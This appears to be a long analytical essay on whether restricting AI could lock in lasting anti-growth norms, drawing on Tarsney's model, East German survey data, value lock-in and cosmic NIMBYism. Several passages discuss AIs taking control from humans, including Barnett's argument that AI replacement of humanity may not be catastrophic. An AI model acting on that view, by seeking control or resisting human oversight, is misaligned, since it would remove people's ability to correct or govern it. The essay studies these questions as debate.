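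That is a fair point about some AI disasters. But if people lost control to AIs, they couldn't vote to take it back the way they could change their minds about being too cautious. So preventing a takeover probably has a longer-lasting effect than shifting public opinion, even if we're unsure which outcome would be better. Barnett's demand works as a rule for the debate, but it doesn't show that the two effects are equally likely to fade.

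The demand is also a problem for critics of restriction. If changes in values usually fade, the precedent argument fails, and the critics are left with the harm to people alive during the delay. Barnett himself doubted in the same thread that moral values would do much to shape what happens to the universe's resources, and expected economic forces to matter more. If he is right, even a long-lived dislike of growth might not do much harm.

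### How quickly a norm fades

In the simplest model, a norm has the same chance of surviving each century. If that chance is *q*, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is *q*ⁿ.

| Chance of surviving each century | Still there after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | Effectively zero |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | Effectively zero |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
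| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

Small differences in *q* therefore have a large effect on long-range forecasts. A norm with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each century is about 14,000 times more likely to last 10,000 years than one with a 90 per cent chance. Nobody can estimate *q* that precisely. The Islamic ban on charging interest has lasted about fourteen centuries, though lenders have found ways around it, so an economic norm can survive for a long time. But such examples are a poor guide to how long norms usually last, because people have forgotten most of the ones that died out.

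Even a hostile norm that survives makes a difference only for as long as people would otherwise have been friendlier to growth. Suppose a hostile society has a 1 per cent chance per century of becoming friendly, and a friendly one has a 1 per cent chance of becoming hostile. The effect of starting out hostile then shrinks by 2 per cent a century. About 13 per cent of it is left after 10,000 years, compared with 37 per cent if friendly societies never became hostile. If growth-friendly societies tend to lose their enthusiasm anyway, as some people think the West is doing now, a restriction can't be the cause of all the later stagnation.

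### Why the date of the big decisions matters

The total harm a norm does can depend very little on how long civilisation lasts. Suppose a norm has a 0.9 chance of surviving each century and reduces the value of each century it lasts by 5 per cent. It lasts about ten centuries on average, so the expected loss is about half a century's worth of value. The loss is about the same whether civilisation lasts a million years or a trillion, assuming that each century would otherwise be worth about the same.

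The norm could do much more damage if it were still around when people made an irreversible decision, such as fixing the goals of a very powerful AI. If the decision came in 50 years, the norm would have about a 95 per cent chance of surviving to influence it. The chance would be 59 per cent after 500 years and only 12 per cent after 2,000. The decision's effects would last as long as the future does, but the length of the future doesn't affect the norm's chance of surviving until the decision.

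How quickly a norm fades can change whether a restriction does more good than harm. Suppose a restriction raises *p* (the chance of a large future) from 0.80 to 0.81 and lowers *w* (how much of it people pursue) from 0.60 to 0.59. If the decisive choices come immediately, the product falls from 0.480 to 0.478, so the restriction does slightly more harm than good. If they come in 1,000 years, about two thirds of the damage to *w* has faded and the product rises to 0.483. The two effects cancel if the choices come about 285 years from now. This assumes that the gain in *p* doesn't fade, which is reasonable if the restriction prevented extinction and less so if it only changed which values AIs have.

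### Tarsney's model

The philosopher Christian Tarsney modeled the same problem in more detail in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. Tarsney asked whether this view survives the objection that those effects are too hard to predict.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years, when the far future begins by his definition. To estimate the increase, he supposes that if everyone worked only on survival for all 1,000 years, they would raise the chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it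 raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He chose this and most of the other figures to be unfavourable to longtermism.

The gain lasts until something cancels it. Tarsney calls such a cancellation an "exogenous nullifying event". A later war might destroy the civilisation that the research saved, in which case the research no longer makes any difference. Or another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans died out, so that there would have been a civilisation anyway. If these events happen at a rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened by time *t* is *e*⁻ʳᵗ. The value of the research is then

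Δ × ∫ *v*(*t*) *e*⁻ʳᵗ d*t*,

where Δ is the change in the chance of survival and *v*(*t*) is how much better it is, at time *t*, for civilisation to exist.

If humanity stays on Earth, *v*(*t*) is constant, and making *r* ten times smaller makes the research up to ten times more valuable. If humanity spreads out at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars it reaches grows roughly with the cube of time. Over a period ten times as long, humanity also reaches about a thousand times as many stars, so the value can rise by a factor of about 10,000. The last two columns below give the value of the pandemic research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

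| Cancelling events per year | Chance of none in a century | Value if humanity settles other stars | Value if it stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.990 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.999 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.9999 | 47 million | 0.01 |

If humanity settles space, the research beats the health programmes as long as *r* is below about 0.000135 a year. Without space settlement, *r* has to be below about 0.000000012, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding for a civilisation on one planet. He notes that less pessimistic assumptions about the other figures would make both thresholds much easier to meet.

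These thresholds don't apply directly to growth norms, because a national ban on AI could shift public attitudes by far more than 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and a dislike of growth would remove only part of the future's value. But the expected effect of a growth norm still depends steeply on its chance of surviving each century. If that chance is 0.9 instead of 0.99, the expected effect on a spacefaring civilisation is roughly 10,000 times smaller.

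Tarsney suspects that *r* is higher for attempts to change values or institutions than for attempts to prevent extinction. Later generations can undo a change in values fairly easily, or make the same change themselves if we fail to. This is the strongest reason to reject Barnett's symmetry, although Tarsney offers it as an intuition and doesn't estimate *r* for any norm.

He also describes a case in which a change in values would have a permanent effect. If the quality of a society's values drifts at random, with no tendency to return to a normal level, a small change today would shift its expected quality by the same amount at every later date, even though nobody could predict the actual outcome. A critic of restriction could argue that attitudes to growth behave this way, but would have to explain why they don't tend to return to normal, since poverty gives people an obvious reason to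 want growth again.

Uncertainty about *r* tends to strengthen arguments for long-lasting effects. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that a norm against growth has a 0.9 chance of surviving each century, and a 1 per cent chance that it is permanent. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is then about 1 per cent, hundreds of times higher than if we were sure of the 0.9 figure. Almost all of the expected harm comes from the unlikely case that the norm is permanent. Tarsney finds something similar in his example, where the case for longtermism is very strong once he allows for uncertainty, but perhaps only because of tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. People who distrust such reasoning in arguments for AI safety should distrust it here too.

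### East Germany

Barnett's historical evidence for lasting effects is how East Germans vote. Economists have studied this case closely because the border had little to do with what Germans wanted. The Allies divided the country in 1945, and the two halves lived under different systems until 1990.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used a large household survey from 1997 and 2002 that asked who should provide financial security for five groups, including the unemployed, the sick and the old. East Germans, whose state had been intrusive for 45 years, were more in favour of state help than West Germans, even after allowing for differences in income and employment. The gap was narrowing, however, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at the same rate it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years. They attributed about two thirds of the change to individuals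 changing their views and the rest to younger people replacing older ones.

That forecast was too optimistic. In the survey's 2017 round, 48 per cent of East Germans and 35 per cent of West Germans thought the state should support families, according to *East and West Germans show preference for different government systems* (2023), which describes a follow-up study by Mariia Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln. The gap was still closing, but much more slowly. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, it would have closed by about 2025 on support for the unemployed, but would take another 98 years to close on support for the sick and 208 years on support for people who need care. Individuals had mostly stopped changing their minds, so nearly all of the later narrowing came from younger generations replacing older ones.

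Even that may not remove the effect entirely. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln studied people born between 1990 and 1999, who never lived in a divided Germany. Those with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and the elderly, although the difference on the other three questions was too small to be sure of. West Germans had also come to favor state support more since 1997, so convergence between two groups doesn't necessarily mean a return to the view that the imposed system displaced.

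This is good evidence that political attitudes can outlast the system that produced them by decades, and Barnett is right to cite it, but it is much weaker evidence about the far future. On support for the sick, the East–West gap shrank from about 11.3 to 9.8 percentage points between 2002 and 2017. If it keeps shrinking by the same proportion every 15 years, about 39 per cent of it will be left after a century and less than 1 per cent after 500 years. A straight-line decline would leave even less. The share of a survey gap that remains is not the same as a norm's chance of survival, but 0.39 per century is far below 0.99.

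Researchers also disagree about how much of the gap communism caused. In work summarised by the American Economic Association, Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann argue that East Germany's unusual history makes it a poor natural experiment. Around 3 million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been especially likely to go. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln answered that if migration explained everything, the people who stayed would not have changed their views after reunification, but they did between 1997 and 2002. That answer is less convincing for the part of the gap that has hardly moved since. But the gap is widest among older people, who spent longest under the two systems, which suggests that the system itself had an effect.

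An AI restriction would probably have a weaker lasting effect on norms than the East German state, which ran the schools, the press and most of the economy for two generations. A ten-year pause on training large models would involve no such control, although a worldwide ban with the surveillance Barnett fears might come closer.

### How advanced AI could make values last

On this evidence, a growth norm would probably fade long before it could affect other galaxies. The main reason to think otherwise is that advanced AI could make value lock-in possible. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI that can do everything a human can, at least as well and as cheaply, would let people build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions or perhaps trillions of years.

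A founder who wants an institution to last has always had to rely on successors, who may misunderstand the founder's wishes or have plans of their own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI could solve this. People could store a detailed record of the institution's values as a digital mind that can judge new situations. Digital error correction would keep the record intact, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters. AI systems that share the values could then do all the institution's work. If some of them drifted from those values as they learned new things, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original or take a majority vote among many copies.

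The institution would also have to survive opposition. If most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up, it could monitor everyone else closely enough to stop them from building rival institutions or leaving for unsettled parts of space. The power to stop people leaving is especially relevant to growth norms, because it could turn a majority's dislike of expansion into a permanent limit on everyone.

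All of this depends on solving alignment, which nobody has done. Forethought expects that enough time and effort would solve it. Forethought argues mainly that lock-in is feasible, and says little about whether anyone would choose it. Few people may want an institution they couldn't later change. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky admits that lock-in is one of the weaker parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history, and that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

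But if lock-in is possible, Pablo's point about the first generation becomes much stronger. A norm would only need to survive until people built the first institutions of this kind, rather than for a million years unaided. Even a norm with a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century would have a 97 per cent chance of lasting 30 years.

Both sides of the 2024 argument can appeal to lock-in. A restriction might leave people hostile to growth just before they make their values permanent. Rushing might lock in worse values, or hand control to AIs that don't share ours. Another commenter in that thread, Emre Kaplan, thought that making a utopia 2 per cent more likely, relative to a mediocre future, mattered far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett replied that the same caution would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution. But the industrial revolution didn't give anyone the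 means to make their values permanent.

### A ban could also prevent lock-in

Restricting advanced AI would hold back the technology most likely to make a norm against growth permanent. This is a problem for critics who argue that restrictions would lock in such a norm. If a worldwide ban on advanced AI lasted 500 years, the norm behind it would depend on schools, laws and parents to survive, and each new generation could abandon it. The ban could do terrible harm to the people living under it and still leave most of humanity's long-term potential intact.

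A short pause is therefore more dangerous in this respect than a long ban. After a ten-year pause, almost everyone who had learned to distrust growth would still be alive when advanced AI arrived. But they would have just agreed to let it arrive, so they could hardly be hostile to all new technology. The more plausible danger is that people would accept AI that provides medicine and comfort on Earth, and use it to enforce a ban on settling space.

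A locked-in dislike of technology might also have effects that keep it from lasting. Forethought notes that an institution could protect its values by halting technological progress, since it would then face few new situations that could confuse it. If it did so too early, it might not be able to leave Earth before the expanding Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

The tension is weaker if lock-in doesn't require the most advanced AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that systems well below human level in some areas might be enough, or even the right mix of other technologies. Under a cap on new models, governments could keep improving the software around existing ones. An international body might also forbid more powerful systems to everyone except its own inspectors, which would give it both a reason to preserve the norm and the means to do so.

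## What is the cosmic NIMBYism argument, and does it apply to AI restrictions?

People could lock in a small civilisation because they prefer not to share the universe with many more people, even if they don't dislike technology. OscarD called such people cosmic NIMBYs in *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 March 2024. The post is about how large the future will be and doesn't discuss restricting AI. A reader connected the argument to AI restrictions in the comments, but that connection requires several extra premises.

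### Residents and would-be neighbours

Residents who oppose new housing usually expect crowded parks, noisier streets and worse views. Most are trying to protect their families or their neighbourhood. OscarD thinks the people who would move in would usually gain more than the residents would lose, but those people live elsewhere and have no vote on the plans.

Existing people could treat future people the same way by keeping the universe uncrowded. In an ordinary town, developers and outside buyers lobby for new homes, but nobody who would build or live in a distant settlement exists yet to object. The comparison assumes that creating someone with a happy life benefits that person, which a person-affecting view denies. If that view is right, keeping the universe uncrowded excludes no one, and the argument fails.

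Residents would fight a plan to bulldoze their neighbourhood, but few would protest if it failed to double in size. OscarD therefore expects preventing extinction to attract far more support than making the future large, and tentatively suggests that people who care about the far future should give the second goal more attention. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) supports part of this, arguing that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if every likely future were either extremely good or almost worthless. A cosmic NIMBY future is neither, since it could be a utopia for its inhabitants and still contain only a tiny fraction of the possible value.

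Such a future would lose its potential only gradually. By Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies move out of reach, a civilisation that stayed small for a million years before expanding would lose about 0.02 per cent of the space it could have reached.

One critic thought the housing comparison was weak because ordinary NIMBYs are mostly short-sighted. Housing shortages worsen homelessness and local poverty, which hurts existing residents too. Someone who wants a quiet universe may not be making that mistake. OscarD mostly agreed, but thought the comparison still captured the imbalance of power, because in both cases a small, organised group decides for a much larger one.

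### The repugnant conclusion

Total utilitarianism implies that, however good a world is, a world with enough people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion". For example, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 80 each have a total of 800 billion. Ten trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 each, have a total of one trillion, so total utilitarianism ranks the second world higher.

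People who reject total utilitarianism can still find the conclusion hard to avoid. Adding ten billion people at 10 to the ten billion at 80 doesn't seem to make things worse if the new lives are worthwhile and nobody already there is affected. Redistributing so that all twenty billion have 50 then raises the total from 900 billion to one trillion and removes the inequality, which looks like an improvement. If both judgments are right, twenty billion people at 50 are better than ten billion at 80, and repeating the two steps eventually leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living. A group of 29 economists and philosophers argued in a joint article that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies this repugnant conclusion.

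The first step takes nothing from existing people, while the second takes 30 from each. A cosmic NIMBY could accept the first and resist the second, so it matters whether newcomers would need what existing people already have.

OscarD suggests that the conclusion seems repugnant partly because people imagine themselves in the small utopia and don't want to lose it. The thought "I wouldn't want to live in a huge, mediocre world" is hard to separate from "average wellbeing matters more than the total". People may present the first as the second because it sounds nobler. If most people react this way, humanity might choose a small future by default.

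This is probably part of the explanation, but Parfit's original question compares two whole populations, and nobody has to move from one to the other. Researchers could test the suggestion by asking people to compare two populations in a distant galaxy with no connection to ours. If people preferred the small, happy population just as strongly, self-interest wouldn't explain much. They may instead be bad at imagining ten trillion lives. Even if self-interest does explain why people believe the small population is better, that belief could still be true.

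The real choice may also be less stark than the thought experiment. A larger population could produce more art and faster science, and offer more ways of living. People who lived as software might be able to edit their own desires, and OscarD expects many would choose tastes that take few resources to satisfy, such as doing mathematics or writing poetry with friends, over wanting a private planet. The same technology would let a dictatorship make its subjects want whatever kept it in power, so being content with few resources isn't always a good sign.

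### From a small future to an AI restriction

The reader who brought AI into the discussion thought campaigns to restrict it could entrench an early form of cosmic NIMBYism, because they would hold back the growth of the AI population and might establish norms against growth and innovation. These are separate arguments with different weak points.

In the first version, AIs are the excluded neighbours. This version holds only if AIs can have lives worth living and a restriction prevents those lives instead of postponing them. OscarD doubted that AIs built soon with current methods would be conscious. The total utilitarian calculation also depends heavily on whether a future run by unaligned AI would have value.

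In the second, restricting AI turns people into cosmic NIMBYs later. That takes at least five premises:

1. A larger future is better, roughly in proportion to its size.
2. Civilisation would become very large if people didn't choose to keep it small.
3. Restricting AI makes people less willing to create new lives or settle space, as well as less willing to build AI.
4. That reluctance lasts until people decide how much of space to settle.
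5. The resulting loss is greater than any gain in the chance of survival.

OscarD's original post assumes the first premise, leaves the second open, and offers no support for the third or fifth. OscarD's view of a similar case counts against the fourth: winning people over to new housing today would probably have a positive but "quite close to zero" effect on humanity's willingness to expand into space later. That effect would mostly fade as culture changed, and the effect of an AI restriction probably would too, unless the decision came soon.

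The third premise is doubtful because a person can want to restrict AI and still want a large future. OscarD, who wants both, replied to the reader that AI should slow down or stop while space exploration, biology and nuclear power continue, and that humanity could expand once it had safe AI. But OscarD conceded that the worry probably had some merit, and that campaigners should be careful to target only the most advanced AI models, not technology in general. The reader objected that AI was the only technology on the list that could produce a giant civilisation. Even if that is true, restricting the technology needed for expansion doesn't by itself make people stop wanting to expand.

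How well the comparison with NIMBYism fits an AI restriction depends partly on the motive. Some people may want to restrict AI because they don't want to share jobs, votes or the planet with a huge population of digital minds, even harmless ones. A ban imposed for that reason would fit the comparison well, and its supporters would have no reason to lift it when AI became safe. A restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe fits much less well. The data-centre moratoria that Jacobin associates with NIMBY politics are closer to ordinary NIMBYism, because residents mostly object to what a building would do to the area.

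### Neighbours who might kill the residents

The biggest difference between opposing housing and opposing AI is that AI might kill everyone, while new neighbours don't normally endanger existing residents. If a town rejected a housing estate because it had a 10 per cent chance of exploding and destroying the town, few people would call the residents NIMBYs. Even someone who cares only about the newcomers should want to prevent the explosion, because it would kill them too.

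Supporters of a pause often argue that AI is the first technology, except perhaps nuclear weapons, to threaten the whole human species. In his 2026 defence of accelerating AI, Barnett replies that major technologies have always destroyed what some people thought of as the world. Farming would have looked like an existential risk to hunter-gatherers, and they would have been right about their own way of life. War, slavery and population replacement wiped out entire cultures. But the human species survived, and Barnett thinks farming was good overall.

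Barnett thinks humans facing AI are in a similar position. AIs would be a new kind of sapient being, and he expects most future friendships, discoveries and acts of kindness to happen among digital people. Treating the end of our species as the end of the world might then seem as narrow as treating the end of one tribe that way. He predicts peaceful coexistence and says AIs turning violent would be a terrible tragedy, but claims that even this would not destroy all value in the universe.

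One reader argued that people who took up farming expected to feed themselves and their children, and probably wouldn't have planted anything if they had known it would lead to their own replacement. Barnett agreed that they understood less about the trade they were making than we do about ours with AI, but said it was still a good one in hindsight. Another reader replied that most hunter-gatherers never made the trade, and that farmers outnumbered them, then killed or outcompeted them. Barnett answered that most people today aren't developing AI either.

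That last answer makes the comparison more accurate but also more worrying, because in both cases a few people impose the danger on everyone else, which is a good reason to give the rest of humanity a say. The people judging the outcome in hindsight are also descendants of those who won. And nobody seriously doubts that farmers could be happy, but whether AIs can be is an open question.

Even if Barnett is right about farming, the comparison is mainly an argument against refusing AI forever. Farming took thousands of years to spread. If a ten-year delay would have greatly improved hunter-gatherers' chance of surviving the change, they would have had good reason to wait, and the delay would have made little difference to later generations.

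### Why a government might forbid expansion

People might also keep civilisation small to preserve order. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a future world government could ban the settlement of other stars because colonies would escape its control.

The argument starts from a long historical trend toward rules that cover larger areas. Foragers enforced norms within small bands, farming societies enforced laws over larger areas, and modern countries coordinate many rules across the world. Hanson expects a much stronger form of global government within a few centuries. Many people would want this government to limit economic competition, overpopulation and changes in their descendants' values. Artificial life would increase that demand, because natural selection would work on it much faster than it works on us.

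Independent colonies would threaten all of this. A colony might let its population explode, or develop alien values, and then outcompete the industries back home. The government couldn't supervise it properly, since a colony 25 light years away would wait at least 50 years for an answer to any question. It would also have to prevent every escape, because a single group that got away could settle everywhere else. Its leaders would also lose status if the colonies became independent. For all these reasons, they might find it easiest to let nobody leave.

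Hanson presents this partly as material for stories, and suggests that any aliens behind UFO sightings must have made the same choice. The argument about human governments doesn't depend on the aliens, and it has some modest precedents. Roman emperors had reason to fear generals who became popular by conquering new provinces, and Ming China gave up its long-distance fleets and moved many communities away from the coast.

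Such a ban is hard to sustain because it must prevent every escape. One reader noted that thousands of people a year have escaped from North Korea, which has the strictest limits on emigration, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. A starship is harder to hide than a person crossing a river, but even if the chance of an escape were 1 in 10,000 each year, the ban would almost certainly fail within a million years.

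Critics of AI restrictions can reasonably cite this scenario, because a body that enforced an AI ban would already have some of the powers needed to stop people from leaving Earth. But advanced AI would make competition more frightening and surveillance easier, so anyone worried about Hanson's scenario should care at least as much about who controls advanced AI as about when it arrives.

### Would existing people have to give anything up?

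Existing people could become extremely rich without keeping the universe's population small. As one commenter on the cosmic NIMBY post pointed out, the Milky Way has enough stars to give everyone alive a whole solar system, and it probably contains less than a billionth of the stars we could reach. Present people could keep the entire galaxy and still leave almost all the reachable stars for new lives. In terms of Parfit's two steps, they could add the newcomers without redistributing anything.

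OscarD agreed that there was plenty for everyone, but thought people might still want to keep it roughly that way by not crowding the universe. Some things also stay scarce however rich people become, such as land in the most interesting places on Earth. The commenter replied that buying these things wouldn't use up much of the universe. A buyer might trade a vast amount of computing power for a house in Venice, but the seller could then use that computing power to support new minds. OscarD accepted that this made the problem smaller.

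Political power is harder to divide this way. If eight billion people created eight trillion others and gave each of them a vote, the original people would hold about 0.1 per cent of the votes. They could own a galaxy and still worry that the newcomers would take it from them. People's fears about AI are much closer to this worry than to a fear of running out of stars. The worry is also more immediate, since humans and AIs would at first share one planet.

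The commenter expected most of the remaining resistance to come from taste. Some people might find an untouched universe more beautiful than one packed with happy minds, or prefer to fill it with art that nobody experiences. Others might not want to create trillions of people who had far less than they did, or to give up most of their own wealth to prevent that inequality. They could avoid both by not creating anyone. Some environmentalists already think that humanity shouldn't go to other planets until it can look after this one.

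"NIMBY" is a rather unfair name for people with these motives, although the future they choose may be just as small. They may be harder to bargain with than ordinary NIMBYs. Some supporters of housebuilding have decided that NIMBYs are too numerous and powerful for attacking them to work, and have looked for other strategies. Paying residents a share of the gains can win over someone who fears losing money, as the $10,000 answers in the data-centre survey suggest, but probably not someone who thinks an empty galaxy is sacred. A better compromise in that case would be to preserve Earth and its surroundings and settle the rest. A total utilitarian would lose very little even if the whole Milky Way were preserved.

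### Groups that grow faster

A majority that prefers a small civilisation may not remain a majority. If even a small group consistently has more children or is keener to expand, it will eventually make up most of the population. If such a group starts as one person in a thousand and grows by 1 per cent a year while the rest of the population stays constant, it will be half the population after about 700 years. At 0.1 per cent a year it will take about 7,000 years, which is very short compared with the time before much of the universe moves out of reach.

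*Burning the cosmic commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies similar reasoning to space. If nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, including how long they stay in one place and how many ships they launch. The colonists who spread most effectively will end up at the frontier, whatever their home society would have preferred.

This reply is strong against cosmic NIMBYism that works only through private choices, but much weaker against a law, because a government that stops expansionists from leaving or multiplying also stops selection from favouring them. The reply also assumes that children mostly keep their parents' enthusiasm, which many children of large religious families do not.

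Faster growth might also fill the universe with the wrong things, because the most successful settlers might be those who gave up leisure, beauty or even consciousness to spread faster. OscarD saw a tension between expanding too little and expanding so ruthlessly that average wellbeing falls to about zero, but had no solution.

### The dangers of expansion

Some people who want to delay expansion have good reasons unrelated to crowding. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes how settlers might waste the energy of whole stars by racing to claim resources, although nobody knows how large the waste would be. A single settlement might also create suffering on an enormous scale, or do something that destroyed all the others. One speculative example is triggering vacuum decay, a change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything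 in its path.

Small risks matter more when there are many settlements. Suppose people settled a million star systems in each of a billion galaxies. If each system had only a one in a trillion chance of causing such a disaster, we would still expect about a thousand of them to cause one. Better defences wouldn't help much if one disaster was enough to destroy everyone.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a more practical case against space expansion in the 2020 book *Dark Skies*, warning of totalitarian governments on Earth and in space, and of wars between planets. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, takes these risks seriously but argues that suitable institutions could reduce them. Neither argument depends on how many people there ought to be.

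Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI guard. The guard would be powerful enough to stop settlers from stealing others' resources, creating vast suffering or destroying the universe, but would otherwise leave them to govern themselves. People might postpone the first launches until they had agreed on the guards' rules and understood the technology better. But a bad rule could last forever, and an error shared by all the guards could affect every settlement. Forethought would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only these narrow rules.

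Someone who supports this delay isn't a cosmic NIMBY, because the purpose is to make a large future safer. But the plan depends on the kind of AI that an open-ended ban would prevent. A pause of ten or even a hundred years would be compatible with the plan, while a permanent ban on superintelligence would leave people to expand without the guards or not expand at all.

### What housing restrictions can teach us

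Only the housing side of the comparison has a large body of evidence. *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2019) used data from 220 American metropolitan areas to estimate how local building restrictions affected national economic growth. Cities such as New York and San Francisco have high wages but allow little new housing, so many workers who would produce more there can't afford to move. The paper's model implied that such restrictions lowered American growth by 36 per cent between 1964 and 2009.

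Bryan Caplan later found that an arithmetic mistake had made the estimated loss of income too small, and Hsieh and Moretti acknowledged the mistake. Brian Greaney then found more serious errors in the model and concluded that the loss was far smaller than the headline figure. Building restrictions can still raise rents and keep people away from good jobs, but the 36 per cent figure is not a safe basis for claims about how much income a country loses to local vetoes.

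Economists had decades of data on wages and rents and still disagreed widely about how much housing vetoes cost, which should make people cautious about the cosmic version of the argument. Nobody has comparable data on a norm that might affect other galaxies in a million years. Large hidden losses are possible in both cases, but we can't use the housing research to estimate the size of the cosmic ones.

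Housing restrictions are better evidence that vetoes can last. People who buy a home in an expensive city become residents and have a reason to oppose building that might lower their home's price. Future generations could behave the same way, since everyone who is born joins the existing group. But higher levels of government sometimes overrule local vetoes, as California did in 2021 when it made it legal to build two homes on many plots where cities had allowed only one. State politicians need votes from renters and would-be buyers as well as homeowners, but people who don't exist can't vote, so this remedy isn't available to them.

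It also matters whether a restriction is temporary. A one-year halt to building permits and a permanent height limit have the same effect this year, but only a town with the temporary halt can catch up later. An AI pause is more like the halt, unless people keep renewing it. Better safety tests could reduce the fear of extinction that motivates a pause, whereas a homeowner worried about house prices may want scarcity indefinitely.

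A local housing veto is also much easier to maintain than a cosmic one. A town can refuse new homes for a century without controlling any other town, because the people it turns away can live elsewhere. Cosmic NIMBYs would have to stop every group that wanted to settle space. A national AI restriction is closer to the town's veto, because other countries can keep developing AI and eventually settle space. Only a worldwide restriction that lasted long after people had worked out how to build AI safely would come close to a cosmic veto.

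## How does total utilitarianism change the calculation?

A total utilitarian judging an AI restriction has to count the welfare of AIs as well as humans. If AIs can be happy, a future full of happy AIs is as good as one full of equally happy humans. This makes a lasting norm against growth look very bad, since the norm could prevent trillions of AIs from ever existing. But counting AI welfare also weakens the usual reason for restricting AI, because the AIs that might take control from humans could have good lives too.

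### Replacement instead of extinction

Bostrom's case for putting safety far ahead of speed works well for an asteroid strike, which could kill everyone and leave nobody to settle the universe. Barnett has argued since 2024 that it works much less well for AI, because the AIs could settle the universe instead. In January 2026 he called this outcome a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but he doesn't think it would be as bad as losing 10²³ future lives.

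In 2025 Barnett described what he takes to be the standard argument for delaying AI: reducing existential risk is vastly more important than speed, and delay reduces existential risk, so we should delay. He thinks "existential risk" means losing almost all future value in the first premise but humans losing control in the second. To connect the two, a total utilitarian needs evidence that AI successors would produce much less value than humans would. Barnett accepts that someone could make this case but says people rarely do. He suspects that many of them simply want the human species to continue, which isn't a utilitarian reason.

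The contrast with the asteroid is a bit overstated. In the 2024 exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt thought that intelligent life would probably evolve again on Earth within 300 million years. If so, even an asteroid might only postpone the future, with about 6 per cent of the reachable galaxies lost to the delay by Ord's estimate. Some AI disasters would also leave no successors. One reader of Barnett's 2026 essay pointed out that somebody might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AIs could keep the power stations running. Another doubted that AIs would build anything like a civilisation, since they might have only brief experiences that end with each task.

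David Denkenberger, who also replied to the 2026 essay, argued that the choice between the two futures would matter unless they were almost exactly equal in value, because even a tiny difference, over billions of years, would outweigh everything that happens to people alive now. Barnett answered that this assumes preventing a takeover would keep humans in control for good. If they would lose control later anyway, prevention would only delay this by a very short time on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger agreed that humans would probably lose control eventually, but said the stakes would still be astronomical even if the probability of that were 99.9999999 per cent.

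Denkenberger is right if the comparison is with people alive today, because a one in a billion chance of securing 10²³ good lives is still worth 10¹⁴ lives. But Barnett's reply matters a lot if the comparison is with another effect on the far future, such as a lasting growth norm. If human control has only a 1 per cent chance of lasting, preventing a takeover is worth a hundredth as much, while the damage from the norm may be just as large.

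### Could AIs have good lives?

An AI civilisation without consciousness would be worth nothing to a utilitarian who cares only about pleasant and unpleasant experiences, though one who cares about satisfying preferences might still value it. Barnett thinks sufficiently sophisticated AIs will probably be conscious. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it can't be very rare. Most leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could do too.

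He also doesn't think that an AI with trivial goals must have a worthless life. People get real satisfaction from buying luxury watches, and a watch isn't obviously more worth wanting than a paperclip, so a civilisation of AIs that loved making paperclips could be happy.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought it less likely that AIs would feel anything. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pain and pleasure may have evolved because they help it do both. When developers train an AI model, a separate algorithm scores the model's output and adjusts the model's internal settings, and the model never receives the score as an input. So feelings might solve a problem that AIs don't have. Shah gave this sort of explanation about a 20 per cent chance of being right, but said he had made the number up.

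AIs could also be conscious and miserable. Pain seems to have evolved because it was a simple, effective way to guide behaviour. One reader of an essay by Christiano worried that an AI indifferent to suffering might use the same method on vast numbers of AI workers. In that case the future could be worse than an empty universe.

But humans might treat AIs badly as well. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. Suppose ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 80, depend on ten trillion AI servants whose lives are slightly worse than nothing, at −0.1 each. The total is −200 billion, so a total utilitarian would prefer that nobody existed. Barnett adds that people will mostly choose AI workers for their cost. If conscious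 AIs are cheaper to run, both humans and unaligned AIs will use them, so consciousness won't favour either future by much.

### What would they try to achieve?

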